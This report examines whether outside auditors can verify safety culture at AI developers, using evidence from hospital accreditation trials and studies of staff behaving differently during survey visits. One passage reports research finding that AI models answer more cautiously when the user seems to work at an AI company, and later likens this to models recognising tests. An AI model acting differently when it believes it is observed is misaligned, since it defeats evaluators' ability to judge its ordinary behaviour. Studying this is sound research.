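# External assessment of internal safety practice at AI developers

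## Safety culture and what it means to verify it from outside

Safety culture is the shared assumptions and habits that determine how people in an organisation treat risk in their daily work, including when nobody is checking. Nuclear safety experts introduced the term in the 1980s, and regulators and researchers have since applied it to airlines, hospitals and, more recently, AI developers. Because it consists largely of attitudes and habits, people disagree about whether an outsider can judge it at all.

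The disagreement has practical consequences. As of December 2026, six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges are voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

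In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier AI developers, companies whose models are among the most capable, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. What these evaluators could learn is far from settled. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) reports objections to the plan. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who reports having audited around 30 AI companies, called it naive, arguing that a million documents help an auditor no more than none and that auditors need access to people. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, objected to the embedding itself, calling it "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

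### Culture and climate

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, an expert panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), first used the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident but did not define it there. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), also by the panel, defines it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and in individuals, which ensure that, as an overriding priority, nuclear safety issues get the attention their significance warrants. The definition deliberately covers structure as well as attitude. Staff who carry out good procedures mechanically do not meet it, since the panel also asked for alertness, sound judgement and a sense of accountability.

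Writers on AI often call safety culture "risk culture". *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) describes two of its elements: a "speak-up culture", in which staff can raise concerns without fear of the consequences, and the "tone at the top", which is what senior leaders communicate about risk. Speaking up matters particularly at an AI developer because someone may discover a new hazard by chance, and the company then depends on that person to report it.

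The organisational psychologist Edgar Schein divided culture into three levels. Artefacts are what a visitor can see, such as policies, meetings and behaviour. Espoused values are what the organisation professes. Underlying assumptions are what staff take for granted and seldom put into words. The nuclear industry uses this scheme, and *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) applies it to auditing AI companies. Schein's method for uncovering the underlying assumptions, reproduced in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*, was to look for places where behaviour and rules conflict with the professed values, then find out what is driving the behaviour. Suppose a developer's policy gives the safety team power to delay a release, and the records show twelve releases and no delays. All twelve may have been fine, but an assessor would have a reason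 to ask what happened the last time someone on that team wanted to wait.

Safety climate is narrower than safety culture. It is what staff say about safety in a survey at one moment. Because it is easy to measure and yields percentages, it often serves as a proxy for culture. Nuffield Trust's *Safety culture in the NHS* draws on the staff survey of Britain's National Health Service, in which 47% of respondents in 2024 said they could meet the conflicting demands on their time, and 30% often or always felt burnt out because of work, down from 34% in 2021. These figures are useful evidence of strain, but they do not show whether a tired nurse skips a double-check that would take ten minutes, and survey results can be reassuring even in a workplace where skipping the check has become normal.

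### A strong claim and a weak one

The view that outsiders cannot verify safety culture has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, no outside method can tell sound practice from unsound, which is a reason not to rely on audits at all. In the weak form, documents and short visits are not enough, but more time and better access might be, which is a reason to improve audits.

One reason for the strong form is that people cannot report assumptions they are unaware of. Caroline Pike, who advises experts on nuclear safety culture at the IAEA, said in World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture* that culture "often affects our behaviour unconsciously". Another reason is that culture has no parts an assessor can count. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI, describes safety cultures as emerging from organisational and social dynamics,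 with no element that a company can install to predictably reduce risk. For example, an assessor can confirm that a hotline exists without learning whether anyone dares to use it.

Edwards's objection is a third reason, and probably the most awkward. Assessors have to spend a long time with people to learn what they take for granted, which gradually makes the assessors less independent. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks and find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends.

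Still, none of these people holds the strong form outright. Pike was speaking at the launch of a tool meant to help organisations measure progress in safety culture, and Chiodo audits companies. *Creating a culture of safety* quotes Cox and Flin, who in 1998 blamed impatience, "scientific ignorance and naive optimism" for inflated hopes of safety culture. Their criticism was about what people expected the concept to achieve, not whether anyone can observe it.

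The nuclear panel answered the strong form of this objection in 1991. It conceded that personal dedication and a questioning attitude are intangible, but said that they lead to tangible signs, and that the task is to use those signs to test what lies underneath. This reply has merit because if culture affects safety at all, it does so through what people do or fail to do, often leaving traces. The remaining objection is that these traces are too faint, appear too late or are too easy to fake, which is an empirical question.

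The weak form has more declared adherents, including some assessors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the safety frameworks of twelve AI developers, which are their published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do about them. It uses 65 criteria, some of them on risk culture, and relies only on the published texts. The first limitation it lists is that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice. It also found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to decisions as large as pausing development, which makes it hard for outsiders to establish whether a company has kept its word. The nuclear panel similarly predicted that every organisation shown a description of good safety culture would say it already worked that way. When documents meet a standard but the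 work doesn't change, the result is usually called paper compliance.

David Manheim and colleagues argue that the value of a safety audit depends partly on how the people being audited respond, since an audit does not reduce risk by itself. At an airline or a nuclear plant, a safety failure is also a business failure, so managers take deficiencies into account in their plans. Where staff regard the audit as an obstacle, it becomes a box-ticking exercise. They patch faults as cheaply as they can or deceive the auditor, as some carmakers did when they rigged their emissions tests. Manheim and colleagues consider the AI industry complacent about safety, and expect grudging compliance at best until the people who build the models make safety a goal.

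Taken alone, this argument implies that audits would work best at the companies that need them least. Manheim and colleagues still support auditing, but they want auditors to examine the culture itself, and they insist that a company must be able to fail an audit. An auditor should report a dangerous fault even if the company repairs it during the audit, because a company that builds an unsafe system and waits for the auditor to find the problem has already failed to build a safe one.

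### What an assessor can look at

The IAEA's guidance, *Self-assessment of Nuclear Security Culture in Facilities and Activities*, covers surveys, interviews, document review and observation as ways to assess security culture, the nuclear security counterpart of safety culture. The 1991 safety report also used work records and the plant's actual performance.

| Evidence | Example at an AI developer | Main weakness |
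|---|---|---|
| Documents | Safety framework, risk register, procedure for halting a training run | Staff can write them for the assessor |
| Interviews | Asking engineers what they do with an ambiguous test result | People guard their words or repeat the official line |
| Staff surveys | Anonymous questions on whether raising a concern is safe | They capture climate at one moment |
| Observation | Sitting in on a release decision | People behave differently in front of a visitor |
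| Records of work done | Test logs, internal incident reports and the follow-up to each | Gaps, and entries that someone filled in afterwards |
| Outcome data | Serious incidents after release | Rare, late and hard to trace to a cause |

Work records have an advantage over other evidence because staff create them mostly for their own use and would have to falsify many entries to change what the records show. The nuclear panel suggested checking the number of pending work orders and how long safety systems were out of service. It also proposed interview questions that are hard to answer with a slogan, such as whether staff follow a procedure when a quicker method is available.

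Records of internally reported failures need careful interpretation, because a long list may mean either that the workplace is dangerous or that its staff report problems honestly. Manheim and colleagues consider an empty list worse, and would treat the absence of failures caught before the audit as a red flag.

Observation is more complicated at AI developers because the model can also react to its audience. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI company.

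### Detection, practice and outcomes

Three questions apply to any external assessment, whether an accreditation, an inspection or an audit. Did the assessor see the real practice? Did the assessment change it? Did outcomes improve?

An auditor may describe a problem accurately without anything changing, since audits produce information for others to act on (Diakopoulos, 2026, *Auditing AI Behavior*). New York City passed a law in 2021 that requires audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*. Practice can also improve even though the assessor detects nothing, because staff who expect a visit may fix problems beforehand.

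In 1966 the physician Avedis Donabedian introduced the terms structure, process and outcome for assessing medical care, and *Whatever can go wrong, need not go wrong* defines them. Structure is the conditions under which staff provide care: buildings, equipment, personnel and organisation. Process is the care itself, such as diagnosis and treatment. Outcomes are the changes in patients attributable to the care. For a patient with a severe infection, the hospital's written protocol and stock of antibiotics are structure, giving a dose within the hour is process, and survival is the outcome. At an AI developer, the safety team and its written policy are structure. Process is whether the team ran its tests before release and whether anyone acted on the results, and the outcome is harm done or avoided.

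*Do hospitalist physicians improve the quality of inpatient care delivery?* explains that Donabedian expected good structure to promote good process, and good process to promote good outcomes. Each link is a hypothesis that may fail in a given case, but assessors are still tempted to rely on structure because it is generally easy to observe and measure. *Global elective breast- and colorectal cancer surgery performance backlogs* cites Donabedian's view that judgements based on process are "less stable and less final" than those based on outcomes. However, outcomes depend on much besides the quality of care, and a hospital that admits sicker patients will record more deaths.

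Outcome data may not be available for judging the safety of AI developers. Stelling and colleagues observe that older high-risk industries built up their safety practices by learning from accidents, whereas some of the harms that worry AI researchers could be global or irreversible. Data on such harms would come too late for an auditor to use. Judgements about AI developers therefore rely on structure and process, and on evidence from other fields about how well those predict outcomes.

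### How much a pass should count

Suppose an organisation passes its assessment. How far should that raise anyone's confidence in it? Probability theory gives a rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(pass if sound) / P(pass if unsound)

The odds here are the chance that the organisation is sound divided by the chance that it is not. The prior odds are those we assign before seeing the result, and the posterior odds are those we assign after. The fraction on the right compares how often sound and unsound organisations pass.

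As an invented example, someone starts with a 50% belief that a company's practice is sound, or odds of 1. The assessment passes 95% of sound organisations and 70% of unsound ones. A pass multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.70, or about 1.36, which raises the belief to 58%. If the assessment passed only 20% of unsound organisations, a pass would multiply the odds by 4.75 and raise the belief to 83%.

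The strong form of the claim implies that the fraction is always 1, so a pass should not change belief that an organisation is sound. The weak form implies that it is close to 1 for documents and short visits. Making an assessment harder to pass does not by itself make a pass much more informative. An assessment that passes 30% of sound organisations and 20% of unsound ones has a fraction of 1.5, only slightly higher than the lenient assessment's. The same rule applies to failures, using the chances of failing instead of passing. Even the lenient assessment is informative when an organisation fails it. It fails 5% of sound organisations and 30% of unsound ones, so a failure cuts belief that the organisation is sound from 50% to 14%.

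Passing the lenient assessment five times would raise belief to 82%, about as high as passing the stricter one once, but only if the five assessments were independent. Five auditors who read the same documents are not independent, because they would all miss whatever the documents leave out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes checking the quality of audits by having a second auditor repeat the work with equivalent access. Agreement between the two would show that the method is consistent, but both could still be wrong.

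The share of unsound organisations that pass an assessment is the most important figure and the hardest to obtain. Estimating it requires a measure of soundness that is independent of the assessor, and enough organisations to compare. This is more feasible for hospitals, which are numerous and record patient deaths, than for AI developers, which are few and have no agreed measure of this kind.

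## Hospital accreditation: compliance scores and patient outcomes

Hospital accreditation is a recurring review against a published set of standards, usually by a private body that the hospital pays. The hospital typically begins by comparing itself with the standards. A survey team then visits for a few days to interview staff, read records and watch procedures. The team lists the shortfalls, the hospital plans how to correct them, and the accreditor decides whether to accredit the hospital for a fixed period.

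To receive payment from Medicare, the US federal insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over, hospitals must pass either a survey by a state agency or a review by an approved private accreditor. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) reports that about three-quarters of hospital organisations pay for the private review. The Joint Commission, a nonprofit founded in 1951, has more than 80% of that market and visits the hospitals it accredits unannounced every 18 to 36 months. Its surveyors, like those of other accreditors, look mostly at structure and process and less at outcomes.

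### The South African trial

In 1998 the South African province of KwaZulu-Natal hired the Council for Health Services Accreditation of Southern Africa (COHSASA), a private nonprofit accreditor, to work with its public hospitals. The hospitals could not all start at once, so researchers chose at random which went first. *The Impact of Accreditation on the Quality of Hospital Care* (Salmon, Heavens and colleagues, 2003) reports the resulting trial, one of very few randomised trials in this field. The researchers drew 20 hospitals of varied size from the province's 53 acute public hospitals. Ten entered the programme in 1998 and ten waited about two years.

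COHSASA's standards contained about 6,000 criteria in 28 service areas, from the operating theatre to the laundry. Its facilitators explained the standards, helped each hospital assess itself, reported the shortfalls in writing and helped staff work on them. After this preparation, a doctor, a nurse and an administrator who had taken no part in it spent an average of three days surveying the hospital. Full accreditation required a score of at least 80% in every service area and compliance with more than 400 critical criteria. In the control hospitals, surveyors scored compliance with the same standards as unobtrusively as they could and gave no feedback or help.

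The average compliance score rose from 48% to 78% in the programme hospitals and stayed at 43% in the controls. The programme hospitals therefore improved by 30 percentage points more than the controls, with a 95% confidence interval of 23 to 37. On the critical criteria, the programme hospitals went from 38% to 76% and the controls from 37% to 38%. Resuscitation services improved most among the areas with enough hospitals to compare, from 31% to 83%. These comparisons exclude one very large programme hospital because it postponed its final survey. Of the other nine, only one had achieved full accreditation when the study closed, and two had reached an intermediate status.

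A research team independent of COHSASA measured eight quality indicators in both groups. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and the effect is the change in the programme hospitals minus the change in the controls.

| Indicator | Programme hospitals | Control hospitals | Effect | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses' perceptions of care | 59.3 to 60.8 | 60.8 to 56.5 | +5.7 | 0.031 |
| Patient satisfaction | 86.9 to 91.5 | 87.0 to 90.1 | +1.5 | 0.484 |
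| Patients' medication education | 42.9 to 43.1 | 41.5 to 40.0 | +1.7 | 0.395 |
| Access to medical records | 85.4 to 77.5 | 79.4 to 68.4 | +3.1 | 0.492 |
| Completeness of medical records | 47.1 to 49.1 | 48.6 to 44.9 | +5.7 | 0.114 |
| Completeness of notes on operations | 70.2 to 72.7 | 65.2 to 69.6 | −1.9 | 0.489 |
| Labelling of medicines on wards | 66.0 to 81.8 | 45.6 to 49.6 | +11.8 | 0.112 |
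| Sanitation | 59.7 to 62.8 | 50.2 to 55.7 | −2.4 | 0.641 |

The median effect was 2.4 points. Only the nurses' perceptions differed significantly between the groups, mostly because they worsened in the control hospitals. That result is weak evidence, because eight independent tests would produce at least one significant difference by chance about a third of the time.

The gap between scores and care is clearest in infection control. The programme hospitals' compliance score for it rose from 45% to 88%. Around the time of the final survey, the research team found soap in 44% of the wards it checked in these hospitals, compared with 42% about nine months earlier. Paper towels were available in 34% of wards, and the share of toilets in working order had fallen from 85% to 77%. Staff may have been unable to provide soap because of tight budgets, but patients on a ward without it face the same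 risk.

The 30 points reflect more than paperwork. The surveyors watched procedures and questioned staff, and a working resuscitation system is a real improvement. However, many of the standards asked hospitals to establish systems, such as a training programme or a way of monitoring risks, and a hospital can have a system that makes little difference on the ward. Salmon and colleagues suspect that staff began with changes that did not need doctors' involvement or continuing attention, such as writing job descriptions and posting procedures, but they did not analyse the standards one by one to test this.

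Nurses tended to feel less involved in decisions at hospitals with higher final scores. Salmon and colleagues suggest that hospitals may have done better in the survey when doctors and managers took charge of preparing for it. If so, a high score could reflect good preparation in a workplace where nurses have little say, which most people would not call a good safety culture.

### How much the trial can bear

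In a commentary published with the trial, COHSASA's chief executive, Stuart Whittaker, and two co-authors argued that poor planning and mistimed data collection had compromised the indicators. The timing was awkward, because the research team first measured the indicators in the programme hospitals about ten months after COHSASA's baseline survey, when some improvement might already have happened. The team measured them again only about nine months later.

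Salmon and colleagues take this seriously but give reasons to doubt that it explains everything. At the first measurement the two groups had similar scores on six of the eight indicators, which suggests that the programme hospitals were not already far ahead. Hospitals with a longer interval between measurements did not improve more. The one hospital that achieved full accreditation during the study did not improve significantly on the indicators either.

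A more serious limitation is the small number of hospitals. The researchers calculated that three hospitals in each group would be enough to detect a 25-point change in compliance, and they raised the number to ten to include hospitals of every size. Ten per group is still too few to detect small changes in care. The improvement in medicine labelling, for instance, was large enough to matter if it was real, but it could have been due to chance. The trial does make it unlikely that care improved by anything close to the 30-point improvement in compliance.

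The trial also provides no evidence about deaths. The researchers had planned to measure neonatal mortality and surgical wound infections but dropped both because the records were too unreliable. Some hospitals reported newborns as transferred even when their own records showed that the newborns had died. Most of the remaining indicators measured process, so the trial is better evidence of whether accreditation changed daily work than of whether it saved lives.

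Flodgren, Gonçalves-Bradley and Pomey (2016), in *External inspection of compliance with standards for improved healthcare outcomes*, reviewed the evidence for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health research. From 3,941 records they found only two studies that met their criteria: this trial and an evaluation of infection inspections in England. They rated the certainty of the trial's evidence as very low, the bottom of a four-level scale. It was unclear whether the people doing the scoring knew which hospitals were in the programme, and COHSASA had carried out the baseline survey about three months later in the control hospitals. The small number of hospitals lowered the rating further. (The review gives the range of effects on the eight indicators as −1.9 to 11.8 points, but the trial's own figures include −2.4 for sanitation.)

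The rating applies to the compliance scores as well as the quality indicators. Flodgren and colleagues consider it uncertain whether external inspection improves compliance, while Salmon and colleagues call their evidence that it does clear. Random assignment and a 30-point difference make it hard to believe that nothing changed. But COHSASA and its surveyors produced all the compliance scores, and COHSASA had spent many months coaching only one of the two groups, so the true improvement may well have been smaller than 30 points.

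### Accredited and state-surveyed hospitals in the United States

Lam and colleagues could study deaths because Medicare records them. They compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that had chosen the state survey, using about 4.2 million admissions of patients aged 65 and over in 2014. The admissions were for 15 common medical conditions, such as pneumonia, and six types of surgery. Data on patient experience came from a separate national survey, which rates hospitals from one to five stars.

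| Measure | Accredited | State-surveyed | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% | 0.03 |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.99 |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% | <0.001 |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% | 0.75 |
| Patient experience, stars | 3.2 | 3.4 | <0.001 |

The researchers made four main comparisons, so they decided in advance to count a difference in deaths or readmissions as significant only if its P-value was below 0.0125. The difference in medical deaths did not meet that threshold. Patients rated the state-surveyed hospitals slightly higher, particularly for communication, cleanliness, quiet and the responsiveness of staff. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission had similar death and readmission rates to those that used other private accreditors. Porter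 reports in *Biased Against Accredited Hospitals?* that Ashish Jha, one of the researchers, concluded that "accredited hospitals do not seem to be providing better care".

The Joint Commission objected that the two groups of hospitals were too different to compare. The surgeon Carlos Pellegrini makes the same argument in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus* (2019). Of the state-surveyed hospitals, 93% had fewer than 100 beds, while about two-thirds of the Joint Commission's hospitals had more. The Joint Commission's group included 216 major teaching hospitals and the state-surveyed group had none. Large teaching hospitals treat the most severely ill patients, and the billing data showed which illnesses patients had but not how severe those illnesses were. The surgical comparison is especially weak because more than 80% of surgical cases at the state-surveyed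 hospitals were hip replacements, since small hospitals rarely perform operations such as coronary bypass.

Lam and colleagues had tried to allow for these differences by comparing hospitals within the same region and adjusting for patients' age, sex, other illnesses and eligibility for Medicaid, the insurance programme for people on low incomes. They also adjusted for each hospital's size, ownership, teaching status and location. Adjusting for size is reasonable when the groups overlap, and they did overlap among hospitals with fewer than 100 beds, of which 1,216 were accredited and 987 were state-surveyed. Comparing these small hospitals separately would have answered much of the objection. The researchers instead checked their results by repeating the analysis with 2015 data. The findings were similar, but this check did not address the difference in size.

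The missing information on severity probably made the accredited hospitals look worse than they were, and adjusting for size cannot correct for that. But hospitals choose whether to seek accreditation, and those with more money and staff are presumably more willing to pay for it, which would make accreditation look more effective than it is. Nobody can tell from these data which bias is larger.

The critics also used the study's results to argue for accreditation. Pellegrini applied the differences in medical deaths and readmissions to the Joint Commission's roughly 3 million medical admissions and calculated 12,000 fewer deaths and 24,000 fewer readmissions. A 0.4 percentage point difference in deaths would matter at that scale, but the confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 0.8 points, which gives a range of 3,000 to 24,000 fewer deaths. The calculation also assumes that accreditation caused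 the difference, and it relies on a comparison that Pellegrini considers invalid.

A more important limitation for judging whether outside assessment works is that every hospital in the study had an outside assessor. The state agencies made unannounced visits, in principle every year, which is more often than the Joint Commission. Lam and colleagues therefore compared two kinds of inspection, not inspection with none. Their results would look the same whether both kinds prevented many deaths or neither prevented any. The results are evidence against paying extra for private accreditation, but they do not show that a hospital could do without outside inspection.

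Kayfes (2026), in *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes*, limits the effect of hospital size by including only hospitals with at least 250 beds. The study compared 946 hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with 97 accredited by DNV, a rival that visits every year and requires a certified quality management system. The groups did not differ significantly on 23 of 24 measures, including infections, deaths and readmissions. The exception was the death rate from heart failure, which was 11.1% in the Joint Commission's hospitals and 11.7% in DNV's. With 24 tests, about one such difference would be expected by chance. Two fairly different methods of accreditation were thus associated with nearly the same results, although this study too lacks a group without any outside assessment.

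### Full and partial accreditation in Denmark

Denmark's national accreditor distinguished between full and partial accreditation, which allows a comparison within a single programme. Earlier research on 31 Danish hospitals, summarised by Lam and colleagues, found lower mortality and shorter stays at fully accredited hospitals but no difference in acute readmissions. If the grades reflected real differences in care, patients at fully accredited hospitals should also have received more of the treatment that national guidelines recommend.

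In *Consecutive cycles of accreditation and quality of in-hospital care*, Falstie-Jensen, Bogh and Johnsen tested this over two accreditation cycles between 2012 and 2015. They compared 14 hospitals that had received only partial accreditation both times with 12 that had complied well. Their data covered 78,387 courses of treatment for stroke, chronic lung disease, diabetes, heart failure and hip fracture. They used 39 process measures to check which recommended steps the hospital had carried out in each course of treatment.

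Over both cycles combined, the less compliant hospitals had an odds ratio of 0.92 for carrying out a recommended step. The confidence interval, 0.77 to 1.10, includes 1, which would mean no difference. In the second cycle alone, the odds ratio for partially accredited hospitals was 0.84, with an interval of 0.71 to 0.99. At that ratio, if fully accredited hospitals carried out 90% of the recommended steps, partially accredited ones would carry out about 88%. The difference was not significant when the measure was whether patients had received every step recommended for them.

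The second-cycle result is modest evidence that the surveyors could tell stronger hospitals from weaker ones. The association was strongest for the partially accredited hospitals that had to submit more documentation, so the accreditor seems to have directed some of its follow-up to hospitals that needed it. But a difference between grades does not show that accreditation improved care, since the better hospitals may have been better before the surveyors arrived. These process measures also do not readily explain the lower mortality in the earlier research. Fully accredited hospitals may have had more resources or healthier patients, or been better at something the 39 measures leave out.

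### What the reviews found

There are many other studies of accreditation, but most are weaker. Pellegrini cites a Joint Commission count of 170 articles on accreditation and certification, of which 135 were favourable and four negative. This count gives a small before-and-after study the same weight as a national comparison, and researchers and journals may be less inclined to publish disappointing results.

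*The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* (Hussein, Pavlova and colleagues, 2021) reviews 76 studies, of which 21 examined a single hospital and only one was a randomised trial. The review is fairly favourable to accreditation, and Hussein worked for Saudi Arabia's hospital accreditor. Accreditation was generally associated with better scores on process measures and shorter stays. It showed no clear relationship with patient satisfaction or readmissions, and the results for mortality and infections were contradictory. Four studies linked it to greater stress among staff.

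The review also concludes that accreditation improves safety culture. This conclusion rests on only a handful of studies, which used staff surveys and so measured safety climate. Most found better scores associated with accreditation, but in one, nurses reported no change. Staff who have just spent a year preparing for an accreditation visit have heard a great deal about safety, which may influence their answers.

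Lewis and Hinchcliff (2023), in *Hospital accreditation*, reviewed 33 existing reviews. Ten of the 17 that examined effectiveness suggested a benefit, but most of the 16 that examined safety were inconclusive. Fourteen of the 33 reviews include the same randomised trial, almost certainly the South African one, so agreement among the reviews comes partly from shared evidence.

Lewis and Hinchcliff mainly criticize researchers for rarely proposing how accreditation is supposed to work. A survey might help because it reveals faults, because staff prepare for it, because managers fear losing money, or because people learn something new from the standards. If the benefit comes mostly from preparation, for example, it could fade once the surveyors leave. Lam and colleagues cite evidence that mortality fell during the weeks of unannounced surveys and then returned to its earlier level. Few studies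 can separate these mechanisms, since most record only whether a hospital was accredited and how it performed.

The expected benefit of accreditation should also depend on the standards hospitals already meet. Vuohijoki, Ristolainen and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of joint commission international accreditation on occupational health and patient safety*, reviewed 14 studies of the Joint Commission's international programme and concluded that it had more effect in developing countries than in countries that already regulate hospitals strictly. The reason may be that accreditation mainly helps hospitals put basic systems in place. That would also help explain why private accreditation adds so little in the United States, where every Medicare hospital must already meet federal conditions.

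### The Joint Commission's overhaul

In June 2025 the Joint Commission (2025) announced Accreditation 360, a revision of its accreditation method that it called its most significant since 1965. It removed 714 requirements from the hospital programme, on top of 400 whose removal it had announced in 2023, and made its standards free for the public to read. Jonathan Perlin, its chief executive, said the new model removes "standards whose time has passed". The Joint Commission's affiliate, the National Quality Forum, is introducing certifications that focus on outcomes in maternity care, heart procedures, spinal surgery, and hip and knee surgery.

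The new model took effect on 1 January 2026. Culture of safety is now one of 14 national performance goals for hospitals, alongside infection control, staffing and medication management, according to McDermott's *Joint Commission announces key accreditation updates for 2026*. Hospitals can also choose a "continuous engagement" option, which offers voluntary contact between surveys. The Joint Commission does not intend to use this contact to monitor compliance. That may encourage staff to discuss problems openly, but it also means that the accreditor's closest look at ordinary work between surveys has no formal role in deciding whether a hospital passes.

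Removing so many requirements suggests that some of them did not protect patients. This is consistent with the South African result, where hospitals met far more standards without a matching improvement in care. With a shorter list, surveyors could spend less time checking documents and more time watching staff work, but it is unclear whether they will.

Kayfes's comparison appeared in February 2026, but it cannot serve as an early evaluation of the Joint Commission's January 2026 overhaul because its outcome data predate the change. Most of the death and readmission figures cover mid-2020 to mid-2023. The overhaul does make a better study possible, because it removed hundreds of requirements for the Joint Commission's hospitals on a known date, while hospitals that use DNV or a state agency did not go through the same change. Researchers could compare trends in infections, deaths and readmissions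 in each group before and after that date. If the Joint Commission's hospitals do no worse than the others, the discarded requirements probably did little for patients.

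## How hospitals behave before, during and after an accreditation visit

Accreditation surveyors visit a hospital for a few days every few years, and everyone on the wards soon knows they are there. If staff work differently on those days, the score may accurately describe what the surveyors saw but still be a poor guide to an ordinary week.

### Deaths during survey weeks

*Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) uses Medicare data from 1,984 hospitals that the Joint Commission surveyed between 2008 and 2012. It compares mortality among patients admitted during the week of a survey with mortality among patients admitted in the three weeks before it and the three weeks after.

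The surveys were unannounced, so neither hospitals nor patients chose the week, and AcademyHealth therefore likens the study to a randomised trial. The study includes survey weeks and other weeks from each hospital, which avoids most of the differences in size and patients that made accredited and state-surveyed hospitals hard to compare. The 244,787 admissions in survey weeks closely resembled the 1,462,339 in other weeks in patients' characteristics, reasons for admission and procedures. The number of admissions did not change significantly, so there is no sign that hospitals turned difficult cases away.

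| Deaths within 30 days | Survey weeks | Other weeks | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals | 7.03% | 7.21% | −0.12 points (−0.22 to −0.01) |
| Major teaching hospitals | 5.93% | 6.41% | −0.38 points (−0.74 to −0.03) |

The overall interval only just excludes zero. The researchers also shuffled the survey dates at random 1,000 times, and the real fall in mortality was larger than 99.5% of the changes from the shuffled dates. A fall of 0.12 points means about 290 fewer deaths among patients admitted in survey weeks, with a range of about 25 to 540. The fall looks larger in major teaching hospitals, but their interval includes the overall figure, so it is less certain that they differ from the rest. Mortality returned to its earlier level when the survey week ended.

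Nobody knows what staff did differently. Surveyors check hand-washing, yet infections with *Clostridium difficile*, a gut bacterium that spreads in hospitals, did not fall significantly. Neither did deaths after cardiac arrest in hospital or two standard indicators of patient safety. Some of these events are uncommon, so the study may have missed small changes. Miller's *Under Scrutiny* reports the researchers' explanation that staff became more vigilant in general. Barnett compares the staff to drivers who slow down when they see a police officer.

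Hospitals may also bring in extra staff for a visit, though they would have less time to arrange it if the visit really was a surprise. Nursing homes appear to do this for inspections. Huang and Hirth examined shift records from all nursing homes in Oklahoma between 2007 and 2012 and found that staffing rose by an average of 6.3% during an inspection. Physician's Weekly describes a later study by Fangli Geng and colleagues, in which nursing home staffing rose in the week before the annual inspection, peaked during it and then dropped.

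The mortality study is evidence that observation can improve care itself and not only the paperwork, since a hospital cannot easily fake its death rate for a week. It is also evidence that surveyors do not see the usual level of care. A similar problem arises when AI models identify a situation as a likely test. Judged by deaths alone, care was only slightly better than usual during the visits, but staff could become much more careful without a large change in mortality, because most patients survive a missed check or a late dose.

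According to *Patient mortality drops during inspections* in Becker's Hospital Review, the Joint Commission responded by urging hospitals to examine what they do differently in survey weeks and to keep doing it all year. This advice is sensible but hard to follow until someone identifies what hospitals do differently in those weeks.

### Preparation and the accreditation life cycle

When hospitals know the date of a visit, they can start to change well before it. *Hospital Quality Oversight by The Joint Commission* (Moffett and Bohara, 2005) studied deaths at 453 US hospitals from 1995 to 1997, when the Joint Commission still announced its visits. It concluded that hospitals improved as the visit approached and that the benefit began to fade afterwards.

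*The impact of hospital accreditation on clinical documentation compliance* (Devkaran and O'Farrell, 2014) describes an accreditation life cycle with four phases. In the initiation phase, the hospital adopts the standards and compliance gradually rises. In the presurvey phase, the three to six months before the survey, staff close the remaining gaps and compliance peaks. After the survey, compliance slumps as the pressure eases and staff return to work they had put off. In the stagnation phase, compliance fluctuates around a plateau until preparation for the next survey begins.

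They tested this at a private hospital with 150 beds in Abu Dhabi, which the Joint Commission's international arm surveyed in December 2009. Every month for four years, doctors who did not know the purpose of the study audited a random sample of patient records against 23 measures. Devkaran and O'Farrell averaged the measures and fitted one straight line to the year before the survey and another to the three years after it:

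score = 75.41 + 2.19 × (months since the start) − 3.95 (after the survey only) − 2.16 × (months since the survey)

Compliance rose by about two percentage points a month before the survey and dropped by about four points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 6.4) right after it. Devkaran and O'Farrell describe the 2.16 points as a monthly decline after the survey, but the figure is the change in the slope. The trend after the survey was therefore 2.19 − 2.16 = 0.03 points a month, which is practically flat. Compliance stayed about 20 points above its level before accreditation, so the hospital kept most of its gain.

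Even the slump may be smaller than it looks, because the first line overshoots the hospital's actual peak. The line reaches just over 100% by the time of the survey, which is impossible, so the real rise must have slowed before then.

Many of the 23 measures concern documentation, such as whether the record contains a nursing assessment, a signed consent form or a typed report of the operation. Six measures fell significantly right after the survey. Five cover consent and anaesthesia records. The sixth, compliance with the time-out, a pause before surgery to confirm the right patient and procedure, fell by about 15 points. Infections and deaths did not change significantly, but one hospital of this size has too few of them for a small effect to be detectable.

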